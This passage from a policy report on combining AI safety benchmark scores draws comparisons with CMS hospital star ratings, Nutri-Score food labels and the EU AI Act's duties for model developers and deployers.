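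Even when a criterion is measured, the overall score can hide weak results in parts of the test. Deniz and colleagues compared each model's best and worst results within a test, for example on different styles of jailbreak. The average difference was 47.0 points for jailbreak resistance and 41.1 for over-refusal, but only 13.6 for unusual writing styles. A model that meets a floor of 70 may therefore be weak against the kind of attack a particular clinic will face. Deployers should check the results by category for any criterion on which they set a floor.

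### Small leads and sensitivity checks

Percentages and decimal points can suggest more accuracy than the tests provide. For example, the original version of HarmBench wrapped harmful requests in 16 attack methods, but Microsoft puts the requests to models directly. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, an entry in a Stanford database, uses results from the same kind of direct requests and marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong models well. Microsoft warns that many safety benchmarks are saturated, yet it still ranks the models. A deployer who gives more weight to a saturated benchmark mostly magnifies noise.

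Microsoft also switches off Foundry's content filters for the HarmBench tests. This makes the models easier to compare, but a customer who leaves the filters on will be using a different configuration from the one tested.

Deployers can find out whether a lead depends on doubtful numbers by changing them. A simple sensitivity check raises and lowers each weight by a few points and notes whether the winner changes. The clinic's result passes one such check and fails another:

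- With the floor in place, Claude-4.5 stays first if the weight on privacy rises from 30% to 70%.
- If the weight falls to 25%, GPT-5 leads by 0.1 points.

The clinic can confidently reject GPT-4o, which falls far below the floor. It can't claim that its weights favour Claude-4.5 over GPT-5, because few people could say whether privacy deserves a weight of 25% or 30%. The clinic should treat those two models as tied and compare them on its own cases.

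It should also check the tests behind the scores. With the weights unchanged, leaving out the Enron emails would put GPT-5 almost 5 points ahead of GPT-4o, a bigger change than most adjustments to the weights could produce.

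## Overall grades and detailed profiles in hospital ratings and food labels

People who rate hospitals or label food have argued for years about whether to publish one grade or several scores. Researchers have also run large experiments on what shoppers understand from food labels and what they then buy.

### How the US government rates hospitals

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, gives hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars. CMS wants the rating to be a summary that patients and caregivers can interpret easily (Quality Reporting Center, 2026). About 70% of hospitals got a rating in 2026, when it was based on 52 measures in five groups. According to Advisory Board (2026), mortality, safety of care, readmission and patient experience each count for 22% of the rating, and timely and effective care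 counts for 12%.

CMS averages a hospital's results within each group and then standardises the average, as *Star Ratings Use Standardized Weighting of Measures* (2021) explains:

z = (hospital's group score − mean of all hospitals) / standard deviation

A z of 1 means the hospital is one standard deviation better than average. CMS multiplies each z by its weight, adds them up and converts the total into stars. Because CMS standardises the scores, the four groups weighted at 22% each also have roughly equal influence, unlike equally weighted criteria in aiXamine.

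When a hospital has no results in a group, CMS spreads that group's weight over the others in proportion to their weights. Without patient experience, for example, the other three large groups rise from 22% to 28% each and timely care rises from 12% to 15%. The total is the same as if the hospital had scored its weighted average from the other groups on the missing one. An AI leaderboard that averages whichever tests a model has taken similarly, in effect, fills in missing results with the model's average, which helps any developer who withholds a bad result.

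### A cap for hospitals with poor safety

A hospital can make up for poor safety with good results in other areas. If it scores one standard deviation below average on safety and one above average on each of the other four groups, its total is 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56. A hospital that scores half a standard deviation above average on all five groups gets 0.50. The first hospital ranks higher, although about 84% of hospitals would have better safety scores if those scores followed a bell curve.

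CMS was concerned that some hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety were getting five stars. From 2026, it limits hospitals in that quarter to four stars if they have scores on at least three safety measures, according to slides from the Quality Reporting Center (2026). TechTarget reports that CMS plans to later take a star away from every hospital in the lowest quarter, which would also affect those with four stars or fewer.

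An AI evaluator that caps its grades should avoid two weaknesses of CMS's rule. The cap applies to hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety, however safe hospitals become overall, so a fixed minimum would be fairer. The rule also exempts hospitals with only two safety measures, so a hospital can keep a good grade because evidence about its safety is missing.

### Ratings that patients weight themselves

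Hospitals and researchers have often disputed the formula. Healthcare Dive mentions a March 2018 report alleging that the formula favoured specialty hospitals over major teaching hospitals. Freeman notes in *RAND Urges More Patient Input in Hospital Rankings* that CMS defended its method but has also delayed some ratings and reworked the analysis after criticism.

Data alone can't settle such disputes. *Rating the Raters* compared four major public hospital rating systems and found that such systems often give conflicting results. It notes that there is no gold standard for how a hospital rating should work.

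Rumball-Smith, Gurvey and Friedberg (2018), in *Personalized Hospital Ratings*, proposed letting patients choose the weights in hospital ratings. They objected that existing weights reflect the preferences of the ratings' creators rather than those of patients, according to a summary in Physician's Weekly (2018). RAND, an American research organisation, published a working version, *Personalized Hospital Performance Report Card* (Friedberg and Gurvey, 2018), which let users set their own weights for seven areas: mortality, safety, readmissions, patient experience, timeliness, effectiveness and efficient use of medical imaging.

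The tool recalculates the ratings for one set of weights at a time, so it doesn't show how many hospitals would move in general. In a rough calculation with CMS's five groups, a hospital that is one standard deviation above average on mortality, one below on patient experience and average on everything else has a total of 0, which puts it in the middle. If a patient moves 20 percentage points of weight from mortality to patient experience, the total falls to −0.4. About 77% of hospitals would then rank above it, assuming bell-shaped scores and no correlation between the groups. The fall in rank would be smaller if hospitals that do well in one group also tend to do well in others.

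It is unclear how many patients have used the tool. RAND built it as a demonstration with data from December 2016. Friedberg told the Association of Health Care Journalists that he hoped organisations that issue overall hospital ratings would adopt the principle. Eight years later, CMS still uses one set of weights for everyone.

Many patients would also struggle to set the weights, since few know what a readmission rate implies for their own treatment. Someone who needs a new hip probably wants to know how well each hospital replaces hips, and reweighting hospital-wide scores cannot show that. *U.S. News & World Report* publishes separate ratings for particular procedures and conditions. These ratings are closer to the use-specific tests that a clinic needs for AI models than to a leaderboard with adjustable weights.

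### One letter or several colours on food

Nutri-Score, which France adopted in 2017, is a letter from A (dark green) to E (dark orange) on the front of a food package. Its original formula comes from a British scoring system and adds up points per 100 grams:

Score = (energy + sugars + saturated fat + sodium) − (fruit, vegetables and nuts + fibre + protein)

Each of the first four items gets 0 to 10 points, and each of the other three gets 0 to 5, which are subtracted, so the score runs from −15 (best) to 40 (worst). The formula has special rules for some products, such as drinks and cheese, but it is essentially a weighted sum with the same weights for everyone.

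The British multiple traffic light label marks each nutrient, such as fat, sugar or salt, separately as red, amber or green. In this report's terms, Nutri-Score is a grade and the traffic lights are a profile.

### Which label do people understand?

*Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Egnell, Talati and colleagues, 2018) tested five labels on 12,015 people in 12 countries. Participants ranked three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one of the five, assigned at random. The odds ratios compare the odds of a larger improvement with each label to the odds with Reference Intakes, a label that consists only of numbers.

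| Label | What it shows | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One coloured letter | 3.07 |
| Multiple traffic lights | A colour for each nutrient | 1.77 |
| Health Star Rating | One star rating in a single colour | 1.37 |
| Warning symbol | A warning for each nutrient above a limit | 1.28 |
| Reference Intakes | Numbers for each nutrient | 1 |

Nutri-Score did best in all 12 countries, even in the UK, where shoppers already knew the traffic lights. Its lead over the traffic lights was small in Mexico, at 2.67 to 2.61. *Objective understanding of the Nutri-score front-of-pack label by European consumers* reports a similar experiment with 12,391 people in 12 European countries, which produced odds ratios of 3.23 for Nutri-Score and 1.68 for the traffic lights.

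These results support a single grade only if it is well designed. People understood the Health Star Rating, which is also a single grade, less well than the traffic lights. The two labels with red-to-green colours came first and second, so colour may matter as much as the number of scores.

The task also suited Nutri-Score, because participants had to rank foods by overall quality, which is what the letter shows. If Egnell and colleagues had asked which pizza had the least salt, the traffic lights would have been more useful. Three of the five researchers belong to the French team that developed Nutri-Score.

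People don't necessarily prefer the label they understand best. In *Consumers’ Perceptions of Five Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels*, Talati, Egnell and colleagues (2019) asked the same 12,015 people for their opinions, and the traffic lights got the most favourable ratings. An AI evaluator that only asks buyers which format they like could therefore choose a less effective one.

### What French shoppers bought

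Understanding a label is useful only if it changes what people choose. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that compared four labels in real shops at the request of the French health authorities. In autumn 2016, 40 randomly chosen supermarkets labelled some of their food, with ten shops using each label, and another 20 served as controls. The trial covered 1,266 labelled products in four categories, such as bread and fresh prepared meals, and the researchers analysed 1,668,301 purchases.

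They also surveyed shoppers in some of the shops. Before the trial, shoppers used the nutrition table on the back of the pack to rank three foods. During the trial, a second group used the front label.

| Label | Type | Correct ranking with the table | Correct ranking with the label | Noticed labels in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One grade | 56% | 89% | 48% |
| SENS | One grade | 65% | 79% | 46% |
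| Nutri-Couleurs | Traffic lights for each nutrient | 61% | 28% | 31% |
| Nutri-Repère | Bars for each nutrient | 61% | 21% | 37% |

Guessing would give the right order one time in six (17%), so shoppers with the two detailed labels did little better than chance. In the control shops, where people used the table both times, the figure hardly changed (55% and 52%). This is strong evidence that people in a hurry find it hard to combine several scores in their heads.

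Purchases changed much less. Nutri-Score increased purchases from the healthiest third of products by 14%, compared with about 8% for Nutri-Couleurs, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nutri-Score had no clear effect on purchases of less healthy products. It improved the average nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought by 2.5%, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. Taken together, the two labels with one grade did no better than the two detailed ones.

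On average, the effects were 17 times smaller than in a comparable laboratory study. Dubois and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that shoppers may lose interest and that people may choose differently when they know they are being watched. Manufacturers could also decline to take part, so many products had no label. The trial therefore supports the claim that Nutri-Score is easy to understand, but not the idea that a clear grade will greatly change what people choose.

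The effect was largest for fresh prepared meals, the category in which products differed most in quality. With only four categories, this is weak evidence of a pattern, but the pattern makes sense because a grade can't help much when the options are nearly the same, or when most of them get the same grade, as in AILuminate's results.

### Readers with a particular need

Carruba, Caretto and colleagues (2021), in *Front-of-pack (FOP) labelling systems to improve the quality of nutrition information*, object that Nutri-Score doesn't show which nutrient determined the letter grade. People with high blood pressure need to know about salt, those with diabetes about sugar, and those with high cholesterol about saturated fat.

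Suppose the formula gives two foods 3 points each for energy, 1 for saturated fat and none for the favourable items. The first gets 8 points for sugars and 1 for sodium, while the second gets 1 for sugars and 8 for sodium. Both score 13 and get the same letter, but the first is the worse choice for someone with diabetes and the second for someone with high blood pressure. Two AI models with the same safety grade can differ in the same way.

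*Why the European Commission must choose the Nutri-Score nutrition label* answers that shoppers choose food in seconds and that only a fraction of them use the table on the back. The Nutri-Score letter doesn't replace the table, which EU law has required since 2016, so someone who needs to avoid salt can still check the salt content there. But if few people read the table, it will protect only those who know they should, so the answer is more convincing for someone diagnosed with high blood pressure than for someone who doesn't yet know they have it.

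The experiments don't settle this disagreement, because they measured how well people judged overall quality, not how well people with a particular condition chose food for it. Carruba and colleagues prefer NutrInform Battery, an Italian label that shows how much of the recommended daily maximum of energy, fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt is in one portion. They cite studies in which it did better than Nutri-Score, but those studies measured how well people believed they understood the label. They concede that its many numbers could make it hard to read.

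One objection to scoring food per 100 grams is that it ignores how much people eat. Vegetable pizza gets a better letter grade than chocolate, but people usually eat much more pizza at once. Failure rates on AI safety tests have the same limitation, because they leave out how often users make risky requests.

A grade can also carry a separate warning. Nutri-Score's developers accept that one label can't also show how processed a food is, and they have tested a version with an extra mark for ultra-processed food. Participants could use it to identify such foods, according to FoodNavigator's *Nutri-Score fake news?* (2023). Egnell and colleagues' results give this approach some support, since the warning symbol moved up from fourth place to second among participants who remembered seeing their label, with an odds ratio of 2.00. An AI evaluator could similarly print "Poor on privacy" next to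 an overall grade, as long as the warning is easy to notice.

### The dispute over the evidence

In a later review (2024), Hans Verhagen, a consultant, and Stephan Peters, who works for the Dutch Dairy Association, challenged the research in favour of Nutri-Score. They found no study that had tested the label on the full range of products in a real supermarket. This is true of the French trial, which covered only four categories.

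Peters and Verhagen's main argument is that the findings differ depending on who did the research. According to the Dutch Dairy Association, 52 of the 56 studies by people connected with Nutri-Score's developers were favourable, while 61% of the 49 studies by other researchers were unfavourable. The developers published a rebuttal, and Peters and Verhagen replied to it.

The dairy industry has its own interest in Nutri-Score, because the label gives most cheeses a D or an E. Besançon and colleagues found that a study of the label was 21 times more likely to be unfavourable if its authors declared a conflict of interest or the food industry paid for it. Peters and Verhagen responded in *Nutri-Score and publication bias* by calling for an independent evaluation.

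Each side's criticism of the other could be right. The French trial deserves more weight than most of these studies because it compared competing labels under a protocol that the researchers published in advance. It had both public and private funding. AI evaluations need similar care, since companies often test their own models or sell the tool that produces the score.

### What carries over to AI models

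The strongest evidence for a single grade comes from people who decide quickly and alone, such as supermarket shoppers, who may choose dozens of products in one visit. A company that picks an AI model makes one decision that can affect thousands of people, and it can spend days on the choice and employ a specialist to read the detailed profile. The company is more like a dietitian who orders food for a hospital, and few people would want the dietitian to rely on the letter grade alone.

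A small firm without evaluators is more like a food shopper, and the French survey suggests that nine separate scores might confuse it. But a firm usually knows what its product is for, so a grade for that use could be as easy to read as an overall grade and more relevant. Food labels can't be tailored this way because the manufacturer doesn't know who will eat the food.

Food is also easier to rate because its composition seldom changes. A letter on a packet stays accurate until the manufacturer changes the recipe or the raters change the formula. According to Sarda, Kesse-Guyot and colleagues, the revised Nutri-Score formula meets 35 of 41 criteria based on French dietary guidelines, up from 26 under the old one. The revision changed the letter for some foods whose recipes had stayed the same.

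Hospitals change more than packaged food, but slowly enough for CMS to rate them on old data. Its 2026 ratings use data from periods between July 2021 and March 2025, so even the newest data were at least a year old. An AI safety rating based on data that old would mostly describe models that deployers had already replaced. A deployer can also change a model's behaviour in a few minutes with a new system prompt, so a published rating needs at least a date, a version and a description of the configuration.

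Outsiders can check a Nutri-Score letter grade more easily than most AI grades, because it depends largely on information that manufacturers already have to print on the pack. Outsiders can't check AILuminate's grades this way, because its official prompts are secret. Evaluators who keep their tests secret have more reason to let independent auditors inspect their methods.

The gap between laboratory and supermarket results for food labels is probably the most useful warning for AI safety rankings. Even if a survey showed that buyers understood an AI safety grade better than a profile, the grade might not lead them to choose safer models. A model marketplace could test this by showing some customers a grade, some a profile and some both, and recording which models they deploy.

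## A common minimum for all uses: the EU AI Act

Hospital star ratings and food labels inform people but still let them choose a poor option. A law can set conditions that every seller must meet, and the European Union's AI Act does this in two layers. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have duties that apply whatever the model is used for. Companies that sell AI products have further duties, the strictest of which depend on the product's purpose.

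The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the current text in a marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act uses "downstream provider" for a company that builds a model into a product, and mostly uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses a finished AI system. The clinic, the agent platform and the maker of the children's app could each fit either term or both.

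### Duties on every general-purpose model

The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models released before then have until August 2027. Developers who release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

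Systemic risk means a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add models below the threshold, taking into account factors such as how many business users they have.

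The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against security breaches. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

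### Duties that depend on the intended purpose

A product can count as high-risk in two ways. It can be covered by EU product safety law, as medical devices and toys are, and need an outside assessment for health or safety reasons. Or its purpose can be on a list of sensitive uses, which includes screening job applicants, assessing pupils and sorting emergency patients. The seller defines the purpose in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. A product with a listed purpose can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task.

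High-risk products must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Two of the rules bear directly on how to combine safety scores:

- The remaining risk from each hazard must be acceptable, as well as the overall risk. A seller therefore can't use good privacy protection to make up for dangerous medical advice, as a weighted sum would allow.
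- The seller must test the product against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. This makes it harder to choose a favourable standard after seeing the results.

The Omnibus delayed all these requirements until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products under safety law. AI systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

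### One model in three products

Suppose a clinic, an agent platform and a children's app all use the same model, which poses a systemic risk. The model's developer has the same duties in all three cases, but the requirements differ by product.

| Product | Is it high-risk? | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic assistant sold as a medical device | Yes, if the device needs an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
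| Agent for mail, files and code | Not usually, but yes if its purpose is a listed use, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Children's companion and homework app | Not usually, but yes if its purpose includes assessing pupils for schools | 2 December 2027 |

The maker of the diagnostic assistant has to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's medical device law. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* reports that the Commission can limit the AI Act's overlapping rules where device law already gives equal or better protection, and that it must set out the details by 2 August 2027. In the same clinic, a tool that only drafts appointment letters is probably not high-risk, while one that sorts emergency patients is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and has to comply eight months before the diagnostic assistant.

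The agent platform has few duties as long as its product stays general. It must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated content so that software can detect it. The Act doesn't require it to keep logs, as it does for high-risk systems, even though logs are the main protection against false reports. If a customer turns the agent into a recruitment tool, the customer takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. The platform must then help the customer with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

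Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems such as the children's app from exploiting age-related vulnerabilities in ways that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The app must also tell children that it is an AI system if that isn't obvious. However, the duty to consider the effects on people under 18 applies only to high-risk products. A companion app for lonely ten-year-olds could be exempt from this duty, while software that marks their school tests would probably be covered. The legal categories therefore don't always match the risks found in tests of children's apps.

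Companies may also find it hard to tell which category they are in. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

### Harm to people outside the deployment

Deployers can sensibly set their own weights when they and their customers bear the consequences. But if a model helps someone attack a hospital's network or make a weapon, most of the victims will have no connection to the deployer, so a deployer that counts only its own losses will give this risk too little weight.

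In an invented example, an agent platform is choosing between models J and K. J scores 90 for honesty and 60 for resistance to misuse in cyberattacks, while K scores 85 and 90. Each point of honesty saves the platform and its customers €9,000 a year. Each point of misuse resistance saves them €1,000 and outsiders €19,000. The table shows the effect of choosing J instead of K.

| | Platform and customers | Outsiders |
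|---|---|---|
| 5 more points of honesty | +€45,000 | €0 |
| 30 fewer points of misuse resistance | −€30,000 | −€570,000 |
| Total | +€15,000 | −€570,000 |

Based on the platform's own losses, the weights are 0.9 for honesty and 0.1 for misuse resistance, and J beats K by 87 to 85.5. If the platform counted everyone's losses, the weights would be 0.31 and 0.69, and K would beat J by 88.4 to 69.3. Requiring a score of at least 70 on misuse resistance would exclude J, which would cost the platform €15,000 a year and save outsiders €570,000.

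Making deployers pay for more of the harm could have the same effect. In this example, the platform bears 5% of the misuse losses. If it bore more than 7.5%, it would choose K even without a floor. But this works less well for very large harms, because a small company can't pay for a disaster that costs far more than it owns. It also depends on someone tracing the attack back to the product.

Applying the minimum to the model instead of to each product also covers products whose makers never considered a particular risk. If 20 products use the same model and only 19 block requests for help with cyberattacks, an attacker can use the twentieth. Protection built into the model covers all 20. The Act's definition of systemic risk fits this reasoning because it emphasizes harm that spreads through many products.

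The argument is much weaker for criteria such as over-refusal. If a homework app refuses too many harmless questions, its users suffer most of the harm and can switch to another app. Patients and children are a harder case because they seldom choose the products they use.

### Objections to a common floor

Someone still has to decide where to set the minimum. Legislators wrote the 10²⁵ threshold into the Act, and the Commission can change it. But the duties for models with systemic risk don't include a minimum score on any safety test. Developers assess their models' risks themselves, and they can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission may invite them to help write. Sellers of high-risk products also make the first judgement about which risks are acceptable, though many medical devices then go to an outside assessor. Regulators can examine the judgements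 of both developers and sellers.

The Act comes closest to setting a minimum on a single criterion in its ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026. A company may not sell a system that is designed to generate such content, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to generate it and lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such content or make it sufficiently unlikely. Even here, regulators will have to decide what "sufficiently" means.

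A common minimum can also block legitimate work if it is too high or too broad. The ban on sexual images could have covered some medical software, so legislators explained that it doesn't apply to uses such as mammograms when the patient has consented. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. That exemption won't necessarily help a virologist who uses a commercial model, since the developer may have trained it to refuse questions about dangerous viruses. In the invented example, K may have earned some of its 90 points by refusing to explain attacks to people who defend computer networks. A higher minimum would then hinder their work, which the table doesn't show. Developers could reduce this problem by giving vetted researchers a less restricted version.

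Some critics think the Act is already too strict. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that it overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mainly delayed the requirements without fixing this. The European Parliament and Council explain the delay more narrowly, saying that late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. That is a reason to settle how to measure compliance before enforcing the rules, but it doesn't show that the requirements are too strict.

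Finally, a floor doesn't rank the models that pass it, as the honesty floor in the first invented table showed, so deployers would still need scores for each criterion. These objections are weakest for a floor that covers only severe harm to outsiders, because few legitimate products need a model that helps strangers cause such harm.

### The threshold is not a safety grade

The 10²⁵ threshold is based on how much computation was used to train a model, not on how safely the model behaves. It directs the most scrutiny to the most capable models because they might be able to do the most harm. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but being on the list doesn't mean a model is unsafe. OLMo 7B, the only system that AILuminate graded Poor, is almost certainly far too small to reach the threshold. A much larger model could have more legal duties and still be the safer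 choice for a chatbot.

The CE marking, which sellers must put on high-risk products to show compliance with the Act, doesn't rank anything either. Two diagnostic assistants can both carry it even if one makes half as many serious errors as the other. Like AILuminate's grade, the marking can help a buyer exclude products, but a product either has it or doesn't. It also applies to the whole product for a stated purpose, so it gives buyers little information about the same model in another product.

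### Could a deployer build a profile from the documents?

Developers must give different information to regulators and to companies that build on their models. The table summarises the minimum information required for each, as listed in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act.

| Information | For regulators, on request | For companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses and licence | Yes | Yes |
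| Size, architecture and types of input and output | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Yes | Yes |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |
| Results of evaluations | Yes, in detail for models with systemic risk | No |

A deployer can use these documents to rule out some models. For example, a clinic could rule out a model whose licence or acceptable-use policy forbids medical advice. But the documents don't have to include any scores for privacy, honesty or refusal of harmful requests, so a deployer can't build a profile from them. Regulators can get the evaluation results but must keep them confidential.

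The Act does require more generally that the information give companies a good understanding of a model's capabilities and limitations. A developer could reasonably include test results to meet this requirement, and many already publish some. But deployers can't compare the models if each developer chooses its own tests. The Act specifically allows the Commission to make developers' figures comparable, but mainly for computing power and energy use.

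The Act will require makers of high-risk products to have a written agreement with the model's supplier that covers the information and technical access they need to comply. A device maker could use the agreement to ask for privacy results or to run its own tests. It will then have to tell hospitals how accurate and secure the finished product is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of patients. This gives the hospital part of a profile of the product it will actually use. The makers of the agent platform and the children's app won't have the same right to information unless their products are high-risk.

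As technology develops, the Commission can change the list of information that developers must give to companies that build on their models. It could therefore probably require scores on a few common criteria, along with the model version and test conditions, without a new law. Deployers could then compare the scores and weight them themselves, and developers' duties on systemic risk would still apply to every use.
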